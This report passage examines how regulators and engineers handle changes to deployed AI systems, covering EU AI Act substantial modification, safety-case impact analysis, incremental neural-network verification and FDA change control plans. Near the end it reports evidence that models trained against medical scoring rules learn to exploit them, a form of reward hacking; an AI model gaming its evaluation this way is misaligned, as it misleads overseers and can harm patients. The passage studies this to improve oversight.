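The vendor of System A recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had declared this kind of update in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But Systems B and C now receive ratings that mean something different from the ones their vendors tested them with.

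Suppose the old version of A rated 40% of patients over 75 as high-risk and the new version rates 25%. The new ratings are better, but 15% of these patients have moved to the lower category. System C will wait for a larger drop in their blood pressure before alerting a nurse. Its vendor tested that looser threshold on patients the old version of A rated low-risk, most of whom were younger. Some elderly patients may get help later, and System D may plan to discharge them sooner.

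C's performance has got worse, although nobody has changed it. A has changed, but its vendor foresaw the change and A still complies. If each system is judged separately, nothing triggers a new assessment. The FAA's rule would work better here because it also covers areas affected by a change. But an aircraft has a single manufacturer that can be told to examine the whole aircraft, and this hospital pathway has no equivalent.

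CERRE points to other parts of the Act that might help, including the provider's duty to monitor a system after release and Article 25(4), which requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a component of it. But in the example the hospital connected the systems through its own records software, so the vendors of A and C may have no contract with each other, and the vendor of A might not know that C exists. Only the hospital is well placed to see the whole chain, and it would have to insist that the vendors tell it about updates and then test the four systems together.

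### Who decides whether a change is substantial

For most uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so it also makes the first decision on whether a later change requires a new assessment. Outside bodies are involved mainly in two areas.

One is biometrics, such as recognising faces at a distance. According to a recital in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), biometrics is currently the only listed use for which the EU needs to designate outside assessors, known as notified bodies. Even here, a provider can assess its own system if it has fully applied harmonised standards, which are technical standards the EU recognises as a way of meeting the law.

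The other is regulated products, which follow the assessment procedure in their own sector's law. If a medical device already needs a notified body, that body checks the AI requirements as part of the same assessment. But the 2026 amendments clarify that a manufacturer doesn't need a notified body solely because its product contains high-risk AI. They also put the Commission's AI Office in charge of any outside assessment for certain systems it supervises, such as those built by the developer of the underlying general-purpose model. The Commission must delegate these assessments to notified bodies.

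This division also affects how changes are assessed. Under the Act's own procedure for notified bodies, in Annex VII, a provider must tell the notified body about any planned change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose. The notified body then decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. A company that sells a hiring tool has no notified body to make that decision. The Act also does not seem to require the company to send anyone a regular list of the changes it judged not substantial, which a US nuclear operator must do. National market surveillance authorities can investigate the company and overrule its judgment, but they need a reason to open an investigation.

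### The new dates, and systems already on the market

None of this has been put into practice yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Industrial machinery will mostly follow its own regulation instead, which defines substantial modification similarly.

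The delay was mainly due to late technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

Guidance on substantial modification is also late. In December 2025, the Commission announced a series of guidelines on the Act (MLex, *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says*, 2025). Its list, in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, includes guidelines on substantial modification, but these do not appear to have been published as of early December 2026. The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk systems in May 2026, but they cover only which systems count as high-risk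 (Bollard, King and colleagues, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, 2026).

CERRE wants the missing guidelines to include lists of changes that do and don't count, as EU guidance on medical-device software already does. Such lists would help with the retailer's four variants, all of which are routine for a commercial product.

Under Article 111(2), systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply must follow those rules only if they later undergo "significant changes in their designs." Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their designs do not change.

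This exemption is broad because it applies to a type and model rather than to individual copies. The Official Journal of the European Union explains that if a provider lawfully sold one unit before the date, it can keep selling others without further certification as long as the design stays the same. A company that sells its first copy of a hiring tool to a private employer in November 2027 could still be selling the same tool in 2035 without ever having it assessed. A competitor that launches an identical tool in January 2028 would need an assessment first.

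It is also unclear how to apply the test to these older systems. The Act's preamble treats a significant change of design as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. But a system that has never had a conformity assessment has no record of what its provider foresaw or what purpose an assessor accepted, and a new use may not count as a change of "design". The exemption also gives companies a reason to leave old models unchanged, since retraining one could make the whole Act apply to it.

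### Whether a provider can avoid reassessment by foreseeing everything

A provider could exploit the exemption for foreseen changes by writing in its initial assessment that it "may retrain, reconfigure or replace any component" and then arguing that no later change was unforeseen. CERRE describes the breadth of the initial assessment as a "strategic choice" for providers.

The Act largely closes the loophole for systems that continue learning after release. Article 43(4) exempts their changes only if the provider pre-determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Under Recital 128, the provider must also have assessed the changes at that point, which is impossible if the change is to replace "any component" with an unknown one. CERRE also considers that changes from learning must stay within the limits set in the original risk assessment. In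 practice, a provider will need an advance change plan that describes future changes and their acceptance tests.

The wording is weaker for other changes. The test in Article 3(23) is only whether a change was "foreseen or planned". Recital 128 describes continued learning as a system "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which doesn't obviously cover an engineer replacing one language model with another. A vendor could therefore argue that the stricter conditions don't apply to the replacement. A regulator would have good grounds to reject that argument, because the Act would then require more evidence for a gradual adjustment than for a complete replacement. But no court has ruled on the point, and the definition has been criticized as vague, including in the Future of Life Institute's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*.

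A vendor that wants its assessment to cover every job in a company has to show that the tool works for every job, which takes more data and more tests. According to datalawgy, in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a provider that presents its system as broadly applicable, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, will be taken to intend those uses too. Excluding them in the terms of service won't help if the provider's own examples promote them.

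A provider that describes its planned changes broadly can avoid a new assessment, but the changed system must still comply with the Act. If the vendor retrains its hiring tool as planned and the new version no longer meets the Act's requirements on bias, the vendor has broken the Act whether or not it needed a new assessment.

Small changes can also add up, and the Act has nothing like the railway criterion of additionality to address this. The fixed baseline helps where the assessment set a numerical limit, such as a minimum accuracy, because the update that crosses it affects compliance. It helps much less with qualities that nobody measured. CERRE suggests checking periodically whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification, but warns that this would add to providers' costs. More generally, it advises keeping routine updates outside the rule so that companies are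 not afraid to improve their systems.

That advice is reasonable where someone independent has examined the list of foreseen changes, as a notified body would for a medical device. It is riskier for a hiring tool, where the vendor writes the list, assesses it, and later judges whether a change falls within it. An authority may not read any of this until a rejected applicant complains, and the applicant is unlikely to know that the model has changed.

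## Finding out which evidence a change has invalidated

When a change calls for reassessment, somebody has to work out how much of the old evidence still counts. The usual method is impact analysis, the study of which requirements, claims and test results a change could affect. It has five steps:

1. Record how the new system differs from the baseline.
2. Trace each difference to the claims that depend on it.
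3. Mark the evidence that no longer applies.
4. Repeat or replace that evidence.
5. Decide again whether the top claim holds.

Tim Kelly and John McDermid of the University of York described an early method for finding evidence that a change has invalidated in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* (1999). A safety case is an assurance case whose top claim is about safety. Many were long written reports, in which an engineer could easily overlook a claim that relied on a test described elsewhere in the report. Kelly had helped to develop Goal Structuring Notation, which represents the case as a diagram, with lines connecting each claim to its evidence and assumptions. An engineer can follow these lines from whatever has changed to everything that might depend on it.

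Kelly and McDermid split the work into a "damage" phase, which finds what the change has undermined, and a "recovery" phase, which repairs it. A line in the diagram shows only that a change might affect a claim, so an engineer still has to judge whether it does. A repair is also a change and can damage another part of the argument.

### A retrained triage model

Suppose the top claim about the hospital triage model is that it is safe enough to order the emergency queue for adults. Three sub-claims support it:

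- **Accuracy:** the model places at least 95 of every 100 urgent patients in the top group, and at least 93 in every age group.
- **Oversight:** nurses notice and correct the model's serious mistakes.
- **Fallback:** patients are still seen in a safe order if blood results don't arrive.

The company then retrains the model on a larger set of past visits. The record of differences shows new weights and new training data. The inputs, the cut-off score, the nurses' screen and the fallback program are unchanged. Tracing these differences through the case gives the following result.

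| Evidence | Sub-claim | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on 20,000 past visits | Accuracy | Invalid | It measured the old weights |
| Results of that test by age group | Accuracy | Invalid | They also measured the old weights |
| Exercise in which nurses corrected wrong rankings | Oversight | Uncertain | The new model may make different mistakes |
| Rota with a nurse on every shift | Oversight | Valid | Retraining doesn't affect staffing |
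| Test with the laboratory connection cut | Fallback | Valid | A separate program takes over before the model runs |

The nurses' exercise is the easiest item to misjudge. In it, the nurses corrected the old model's typical mistakes, such as putting a visibly grey and sweating man near the bottom of the queue. They may miss the new model's mistakes if those are less obvious. A hurried reviewer would probably still mark the exercise valid, because the nurses and their screen haven't changed. Tracing will reveal the problem only if somebody wrote down the assumption that future mistakes would resemble the ones in the exercise.

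Retraining can invalidate the test set as well as the accuracy result. If the larger training set includes the 20,000 test visits, the company can't repeat the accuracy test on them, because a model tends to do well on cases it has already learned from.

Suppose the company collects 8,000 new visits. The retrained model places 96 of every 100 urgent patients in the top group, but only 91 of every 100 urgent patients over eighty. The nurses repeat their exercise with the new model's mistakes and correct as many as before. The accuracy sub-claim has still failed, so the top claim no longer has enough support.

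The company could keep the old model, or ask for a certificate that excludes patients over eighty. It could also lower the cut-off score for those patients. That would put more urgent older patients in the top group, but also more who could safely wait. If the group grows by a quarter, the nurses have more rankings to check, and it is again uncertain whether the results of their exercise still apply. The company would have to go back to step 1 with the new cut-off as the change.

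Impact analysis preserved two of the five pieces of evidence, and neither was about the model's behaviour. It would save more work for a system with more conventional parts, but the diagram would also be larger. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey reporting that engineers still maintain safety cases largely by hand and that their impact analyses tend to mark too much evidence as doubtful. Marking too much is safer than marking too little, but the analysis saves no work if it marks everything.

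### Two recent designs

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, by Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), offers reusable patterns for arguments about AI. One of them, the continuous-evolution pattern, is for systems that change often. Its top claim is that the system "remains acceptably safe after update U", and four kinds of support sit beneath it:

- The developer followed a formal change-control procedure, including a way to return to the old version.
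- The new version does not score significantly worse on safety benchmarks than the previous version or another chosen system.
- Safety measurements taken during use stay within limits that the developer set beforehand.
- Records show that somebody revalidated and approved the updated case.

The pattern reopens the top claim at every update, so nobody can assume that an old approval carries over. But small declines can still add up, as in the railway example, unless the developer does what the pattern allows and compares each new version with the last fully assessed one.

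Lee and colleagues did not test this pattern. Their case study applied another pattern from the same collection to a government system in which GPT-4o replaced one of the two people who score suppliers' bids. On 200 synthetic bids, the inconsistency rate was 2.8% for a human paired with the AI and 3.0% for two humans. These results cover only one version of the system, so they don't show how well the case would hold up after an update. Lee and colleagues say that several things needed for frequent updates are missing, including agreed standards and reliable tools for revising the argument when the system's behaviour changes. They also expect the volume of live data to be a problem.

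The framework by Abeywickrama and colleagues is closer to a working tool. Engineers attach labels to the claims in a Goal Structuring Notation diagram. A label might name the monitor that tracks an assumption, or set a minimum confidence score, such as 0.95, below which the claim reopens. Another gives the estimated time and effort needed to produce the evidence again.

When an update arrives or a monitor raises an alarm, the engineers gather the differences, the logs and the reopened claims, then sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. They prioritize the invalid and uncertain claims by how much effort each takes to resolve and how much safety relies on it. Software can rerun the checks that take little effort, while people handle the difficult or high-stakes ones.

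So far, the researchers have built only the part that works before a system goes into use. They tried it on an illustrative design for a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store, measures radiation, slows down when the reading is high and stops when it is critical. Their plugin works with PRISM, a program that uses a mathematical model of the robot to calculate the probability of events such as entering a forbidden zone. Whenever an engineer saves changes to the list of properties to check, the plugin reruns PRISM and rebuilds the corresponding part of the assurance case.

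People still have to insert the labels and link in the results from a second checking tool by hand. Responding to monitors and updates is left to future work, as is handling learned components. The automation therefore covers only the easiest case, in which a computer can fully recheck an exact model of the design. No plugin can answer the triage company's hardest question, which was whether an old exercise with nurses still counted as evidence.

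### Impact analysis reports under the Common Criteria

Computer security has had an official procedure for impact analysis since the mid-2000s. The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards, firewalls and operating systems. A laboratory evaluates one version of a product, and a certification body issues the certificate. The countries that recognise one another's certificates have agreed rules, called *Assurance Continuity*, for what happens when the product changes.

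A developer who wants the certificate to cover a new version writes an impact analysis report. It describes each change, identifies the documents and test results that the change affects, and explains how the developer has updated them. It also concludes whether the effect on security is minor or major. The certification body reviews the report and chooses between two routes:

- **Maintenance:** if the changes are minor, the body extends the certificate to the new version and publishes a short report, without a full evaluation.
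- **Re-evaluation:** if they are major, a laboratory evaluates the new version, reusing earlier results where they still apply.

For example, a firewall developer who fixes a fault in the traffic statistics screen could expect the change to be handled as maintenance. A new way for administrators to log in remotely would probably need re-evaluation. Several minor changes can also add up to a major one.

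This procedure is stricter than the rules for nuclear plants and aircraft in one respect, because an outside body decides whether a change is minor. However, that body relies mainly on the developer's account, and a developer can't report an effect it hasn't noticed. Boeing's paperwork on MCAS had the same weakness.

Maintenance also covers only what the developer changed. The certification body does not check the product against attacks discovered since the original evaluation, so a product with a recently maintained certificate can still be vulnerable to them. Finding out whether it is vulnerable requires a new security assessment.

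The procedure works because a firewall's developer can usually say which test results a change affects. A developer who has retrained a neural network would have to list nearly every test of its behaviour as affected. If developers report this honestly, most retrained models would need re-evaluation under this procedure.

### Reusing a mathematical proof

For small neural networks, formal verification can sometimes give stronger evidence than testing, because it can prove something about every input in a range, while a test covers a limited number of inputs. For example, it might prove that a heart-rate error of up to five beats per minute will not drop any urgent patient out of the top group. Such proofs take a lot of computing time, and until recently engineers had to start again whenever the weights changed.

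*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) introduced IVAN, a tool that reuses part of the earlier proof. It works with networks in which each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, and zero otherwise. The verifier first calculates a rough range for the network's output. If the whole range is safe, the proof is finished. If not, the verifier picks a neuron and considers separately the case where its total is positive and the case where it is not, which gives a narrower range for each. It keeps splitting the unsettled cases until it has proved them all safe or found an input that breaks the rule.

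The splits form a tree, and a poor choice of neurons can make it very large. IVAN keeps the tree from the old network's proof, removes the splits that didn't help, and starts the new network's proof from what remains. In a toy example with four neurons, a proof from scratch took nine range calculations, while IVAN took three.

IVAN reuses the plan of the proof but recalculates the ranges with the new weights, so it doesn't assume that any part of the network's behaviour has stayed the same. This makes it safe to use after a change, but it also means that IVAN speeds up the reassessment without reducing how much must be reassessed.

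Ugare and colleagues also proved a limit within which the old verdict itself carries over. It applies to changes in the last layer of the network:

δ ≤ m / (c × η)

Here δ is the overall size of the change in the weights, m is the margin by which the old proof succeeded, η is the largest signal that can enter the last layer, and c measures how strongly the property depends on the outputs. If m is 2, η is 10 and c is 1, the old proof still holds for any δ up to 0.2. The limit doesn't apply if the earlier layers also change, as they usually do in retraining.

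The researchers tested IVAN mainly on networks whose weights they had rounded to save memory. IVAN was on average 2.4 times as fast as starting again for networks that classify small images, and 3.8 times as fast for networks that help aircraft avoid collisions. In the best case, it cut the time from 75.5 seconds to 1.7, a 43-fold speedup. The networks had between 300 and 9,508 neurons.

The gains disappeared as the changes grew. When the researchers randomly shifted every weight by 2%, IVAN was still 1.3 to 2 times as fast as starting again on the five image networks. At 10%, it was slower on four of the five, because the old tree no longer suited the new network. According to the researchers, even the 2% shift changed the network more overall than rounding or ordinary fine-tuning does. IVAN should therefore help after a light adjustment, but may be no use after a model is retrained from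 scratch.

Later work has improved on this without removing the limits. Olive, a tool from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues in *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (2025), uses the old tree to check the cases most likely to contain a failure first. On 1,445 problems from 15 altered networks, it was clearly faster than IVAN when the new network broke the rule, and about as fast when it didn't. An assessor could use it to reject a bad update quickly, but approving a good one would take about as long as with IVAN. For compressed networks, *MUC-G4* (2025) records which combinations of neuron states the old proof ruled out and uses them to guide the search in the compressed version.

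Old conclusions are easier to keep when the network stays the same and only the question changes. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis et al., 2026) shows that if a combination of neuron states is impossible for a range of inputs, it is also impossible for any narrower range within it. Reusing these results made verification up to 1.9 times as fast. The same logic applies to certificates. If a hospital restricts a model to some of the patients it was certified for, a proof that covered all of them still holds. An average accuracy figure may not hold, since the model may do worse on the patients who remain.

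Reusing proofs can fail to save time even when the network hasn't changed. In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) studied a method that stores a proved range partway through the network and skips the remaining layers whenever the range for a new question falls inside it. In networks with seven layers of 200 neurons, they found that the benefit varied widely with how the network had been trained, and that reuse sometimes slowed verification down. Their own tool, which turns reuse off when it predicts no benefit, was on average 1.13 times as fast as the earlier method.

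All of these networks are tiny next to a large language model, which has billions of weights. Formal verification of a language model is also hard because nobody can write down exactly what a correct answer to an open-ended question looks like. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) conclude that formal verification faces "severe scalability and specification challenges" with such models, and recommend applying it to the parts around the model instead.

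### Whether the effects of a change stay in one place

Impact analysis saves work only if some of the evidence remains valid after a change. Because a learned model is entangled, an engineer cannot use the system diagram to determine that the result for patients under forty still holds and only the result for patients over eighty must be discarded.

A system is easier to reassess after a change if it is built from separate modules. Suppose a self-driving car has one network that lists the objects around the car and a separate program that plans a route from the list. If engineers retrain the network and it still produces the kind of list that the planner was tested on, those tests remain good evidence about the planner. The engineers have to retest the network and then run some tests of the whole car.

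Zheng and colleagues propose a written contract for each learned component, stating the conditions it needs and the requirements its output should meet. The contract covers matters such as units, timing, how the component expresses uncertainty, and what it outputs when it can't identify its input. Engineers can then check a new version against the contract before deciding which other tests to repeat.

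A contract that fixes only the output format would not be enough. In the hospital with four connected systems, System A's ratings kept their format after its update, but System C's alarm settings no longer suited the patients in the low-risk group. A useful contract would have limited the share of older patients in that group, but only someone who knew how the vendor had tested System C would have thought to include that limit.

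Contracts can also be individually sound but incompatible. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* describes how components that engineers have verified separately can fail as a system because their assumptions conflict. For instance, one component might assume that the robot can always stop safely, while another has it carrying a load that it would drop if it stopped. The whole system therefore needs testing even when every module meets its contract.

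Some researchers are trying to create similar boundaries inside a learned model. *BlockCert* (2025) treats a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, as a series of blocks. It builds a simpler substitute for each block, with a certificate recording how closely the substitute matches the original on a chosen set of data. This could show which blocks an update has altered. But if an early block changes, the later blocks receive different inputs, which their certificates may not cover even though the blocks themselves have not changed.

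Another approach is to restrict the update. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) describes how a company could prove that its new model differs from a trusted one only in permitted ways, without revealing the weights. The rule might allow only changes with a simple mathematical structure, which many companies already use because they take less compute to train. This would help with the first step of impact analysis, since an assessor could check the recorded difference without trusting the company's word. But because the rule limits only the form of the change, an update can satisfy it and still make the model worse for older patients.

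The effects of a change stay local more reliably when the change itself happens in a specific place. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) deals with a proof that a machine will stay out of dangerous areas. When a new dangerous area appears, the method repairs the proof only in a region around it, by adjusting the final layer of an existing proof from another region. A retrained triage model has no equivalent region, because the patients whose scores changed may have nothing obvious in common.

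The practical course is to treat every test of a retrained model's behaviour as invalid until it is repeated, and to look for reusable evidence about the parts of the system around the model. This favours modular systems, but certifying them module by module is still mostly a plan. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), which argues for modular military software, sets a goal of first demonstrating incremental certification in 2027–2029.

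## Approving changes in advance

If retraining a model invalidates nearly every test of its behaviour, somebody has to repeat those tests after each update. A regulator can avoid reviewing the results every time by agreeing in advance which changes the developer may make and which tests each new version must pass. The most developed scheme of this kind is the FDA's predetermined change control plan, which a manufacturer submits with a medical device.

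### The ordinary rule for software changes

Many medical devices reach the US market through a procedure called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale (the predicate). Under FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), a later change needs a new 510(k) if it "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or is a major change to the intended use. The manufacturer makes this judgement first and must keep records of the change either way.

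A company that retrains its model to find tumours much better will probably need a new 510(k), because the guidance covers any change intended to significantly affect safety or effectiveness, including improvements. The company must also look for unintended effects, such as a new operating system that interferes with the device's drivers. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reported that a 2016 draft of the guidance usually exempted security fixes that affect nothing else and changes that only return a device to its cleared specification.

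A company that wants to retrain its model every few months could therefore need a new submission each time. Many companies have avoided this by not updating their models. When the FDA finalised its guidance on change plans in December 2024, Healthcare Dive described the AI devices then on the market as "locked".

### The legal exception

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* traces the idea of a change plan to an FDA paper from 2019. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022, in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A manufacturer doesn't need a new submission for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has authorised. The device must stay within its intended use, and the FDA can set performance requirements for the changes. The section covers all types of device, as the FDA pointed out in a webinar, so a manufacturer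 could also use a plan for a device without AI.

Section 515C also prevents companies from using unreviewed updates as the baseline for other products. If a device has been changed under a plan, a company that cites it as the predicate for a new device must compare the new device with the version the FDA authorised before those changes. The updated version can serve as a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

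### The three parts of a plan

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes in detail the three parts that a plan for an AI device should contain. The current version, issued in August 2025, recommends the same three. Like all FDA guidance, it is not binding.

The description of modifications lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make. The FDA wants a small number of specific, testable changes. Suitable ones include retraining on new data from the same kind of patients, accepting images from more scanner models, and tuning the device for a subgroup of the patients it already covers. The manufacturer should also say how often it expects to update the device, whether software will make the changes automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

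In the modification protocol, the manufacturer explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The manufacturer sets the pass marks before anyone knows the results, and keeps the test data away from the developers. It should compare each new version with both the previous version and the original, because comparing with the original would reveal small declines that add up, as in the railway example.

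The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each planned change, how the changes affect one another, and what happens if the manufacturer makes all of them. Because it is done before the new version exists, it can cover only effects that somebody has predicted.

### When an update fails its tests or falls outside the plan

According to the FDA, the protocol should commit the manufacturer to recording any failure and not releasing the update. The manufacturer can repeat the test if an investigation shows that the failure had a cause unrelated to the plan, such as a technician loading the wrong files. This exception is reasonable but open to abuse, since a company that badly wants to release an update has a reason to keep looking for an unrelated cause.

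If a change isn't in the plan, the ordinary rule applies. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software in an intensive-care unit raises an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as the software still detects nearly as many unstable patients as the original did. After retraining, the manufacturer discovers that the model can also predict instability before it begins. The plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer needs a new submission before it can advertise this ability.

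A listed change can also fall outside the plan if the manufacturer doesn't follow the protocol. In another example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to establish the correct answers by a different method than the protocol specifies, so it needs a new submission. Selling a device that departs from its plan is generally illegal, and the FDA can have the device seized or seek a court order. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new submission too.

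### Fibresolve, an authorised device

Fibresolve, made by the California company IMVARIA, analyses chest CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung disease that doctors find hard to distinguish from more than 200 related ones. The FDA authorised it in 2024, along with a plan for changing it. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update made under that plan. Some of the researchers work for IMVARIA.

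Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second neural network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and combines its output with the old network's. If any of the extra information is missing, the software uses version 1.

The team tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the software identifies, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the software rules out.

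| Measure | Minimum | Largest allowed drop from version 1 | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Above 30% | 10 points | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| Specificity | Above 80% | 10 points | 86.6% | 88.0% |

Version 2 passed. The two versions disagreed about 10 of the 300 patients, and version 2 was right about 8 of them. That is too few to show that it is better, but the plan required only that it not be much worse. Even if version 2 had found three fewer patients with the disease than version 1, instead of three more, it would have stayed within the 10-point limit, allowing for statistical uncertainty. But it might then have failed to show a sensitivity above 30%, so using both limits is better than using either alone.

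IMVARIA had validated version 1 on the same 300 patients. Reusing their data makes the comparison fair and saves the cost of a new clinical study. The company had kept these patients out of the training data, but it already knew how version 1 had performed on them. In its 2024 guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers who reuse test data how they will prevent developers from learning too much about it. The cases came from registries and trials that enrolled patients between 2005 and 2018, so the result is weaker evidence about patients in 2026.

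Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues found that both versions detected only about 12% of cases among patients with near-normal lung capacity. A limit based on the old version can stop an update from making the device much worse, but it doesn't require the manufacturer to fix existing problems.

### How many devices have plans, and what the public can see

Few manufacturers use these plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, examined the AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that 43 of 794 devices (5.4%) had a plan.

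An earlier study, *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found a much higher share for 2024 alone: 28 of 168 devices, or 16.7%, had plans. The two counts are compatible only if most of the 43 plans date from 2024, which is possible, but the studies may also have selected devices differently. Of the 28 plans, 15 were for radiology devices, 4 for neurology and 3 for anaesthesiology.

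Most plans are at least partly public. Eglovitch reports that 90% of the 43 had a published list of planned changes and 83% had a published protocol. The researchers also looked for an impact assessment and a plan for notifying users, and only 72% covered all four elements. Of the plans that included a method for telling users about a change, 70% relied at least partly on the label or instructions and 33% on a message in the software. Doctors who have used a device for years may not reread its instructions, so some could miss an update.

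The public learns less about what happens after authorisation. The FDA recommends that manufacturers update the label with the device's current performance and a description of the data behind the change. The full test results stay in the company's records, which FDA inspectors can ask to see. If the manufacturer later makes a new submission, it should summarise the changes it has already made, but the FDA doesn't intend to review them again. An update can therefore reach hospitals before anyone outside the company has checked whether it passed its tests.

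Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible "missed opportunity" and attribute it to barriers that nobody has yet identified. Inexperience doesn't seem to be the main barrier, since they found the process generally accessible to both new and established manufacturers.

### Europe and systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act has a similar exemption for changes that a provider has defined and documented at the initial assessment, but it is much less developed. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how precisely the provider must define the permitted changes. The FDA reviews every plan, whereas the vendor of a hiring tool in the EU would assess its own.

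European medical devices face outside review. According to RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook chapter, a device can already change within limits covered by its conformity assessment, as long as the manufacturer keeps to its agreement with the notified body. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* describes a proposal to add change plans explicitly to EU device law.

Neither scheme forbids a system that keeps learning in use. The FDA says it will consider plans for automatic updates and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries for them. But both schemes work best when someone can test a finished version before release, which isn't possible with a model that adjusts itself after every patient.

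The correct answers may also arrive late. In the Fibresolve study, the median time from first assessment to final diagnosis was 213 days. A model that learned from those diagnoses would be using cases about seven months old, and its manufacturer would wait as long to find out whether the latest adjustment had helped. If each hospital's copy learned separately, each copy would also need its own test data.

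Learning can also change a device's purpose. The RAPS chapter describes a hypothetical system for detecting one form of dementia that gradually learns to detect another. Detecting the second form would be a new intended purpose and require a new assessment. According to the chapter, no medical-device law allows a product to go beyond its assessed limits through learning.

A manufacturer can avoid much of this by letting a copy of the model learn in the background and releasing a frozen version whenever one passes the tests. This fits both schemes, but it gives up immediate adaptation, the main attraction of continuous learning. So far the problem is mostly hypothetical in medicine. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (April 2026) reports that most of the more than 1,250 AI devices authorised in the US use fixed algorithms.

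AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using other software, can change their behaviour by accumulating memories even if their weights stay the same. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently satisfy the AI Act if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. A list of permitted changes doesn't help a provider that can't tell which changes have happened.

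### Whether to approve changes that nobody has seen

The main argument for advance plans is speed. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, warns that without such plans, reviews could delay improvements for patients. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues say that updates like these could previously take years to reach clinics, but they do not say how much time their own plan saved.

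Plans approved in advance are of limited use for repairs, because a manufacturer can list only the changes it foresees and the most urgent faults are often those nobody expected. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* says that developers of innovative AI often can't tell at the time of submission what they will want to change. A plan for regular retraining will still cover any fault that more data of the same kind can fix. But a broader plan would be harder for the FDA to assess, and *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan is not "blanket permission" to replace the model or let it learn freely.

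A better argument for plans is that they commit manufacturers to clear limits. Under the ordinary rule, a company decides whether a change is significant after it has built the new version and wants to sell it. A plan requires the company to set the passing standard before it sees the test results, and the company can't quietly lower that standard later.

Critics can object that the FDA is approving models that don't exist yet. Before it authorises a plan, it must be satisfied that every listed change is safe and effective, but with an entangled model nobody can tell from a description of a change which patients will get different results. A defender would reply that the FDA is approving the test each update must pass, much as a licensing authority approves a driving test without meeting every future driver. On this view, a bad update would fail the test and never reach patients.

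This reply depends on the quality of the test. Fibresolve's numerical limits applied to all patients together. The team also checked subgroups, but many were too small to reveal a modest decline. In an ordinary submission, an FDA reviewer who noticed a strange pattern in the results could ask about it before the new version went on sale. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) criticizes current guidance for not specifying how to quantify safety over time. It proposes ongoing limits on measures such as calibration, which is whether, for example, about 20% of patients given a 20% risk fall ill.

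The test is harder to trust if another AI system marks it. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) discusses manufacturers who use a language model to judge a medical model's outputs and choose between possible updates. It cites early evidence that models trained against medical scoring rules learn to exploit them, so the chosen update might score well without helping patients. The FDA's guidance sets no accuracy thresholds for such judges. The paper therefore proposes that updates chosen this way also undergo an independent clinical evaluation under the plan.

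For other updates, the FDA could ask manufacturers to send it test results on the day of release, without making them wait for approval. Aircraft manufacturers already send in data on minor changes after approving the changes themselves. Patients would get improvements just as quickly, and a reviewer could spot a bad update before it had been in use for long.

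## Statistical tests for accepting an updated model

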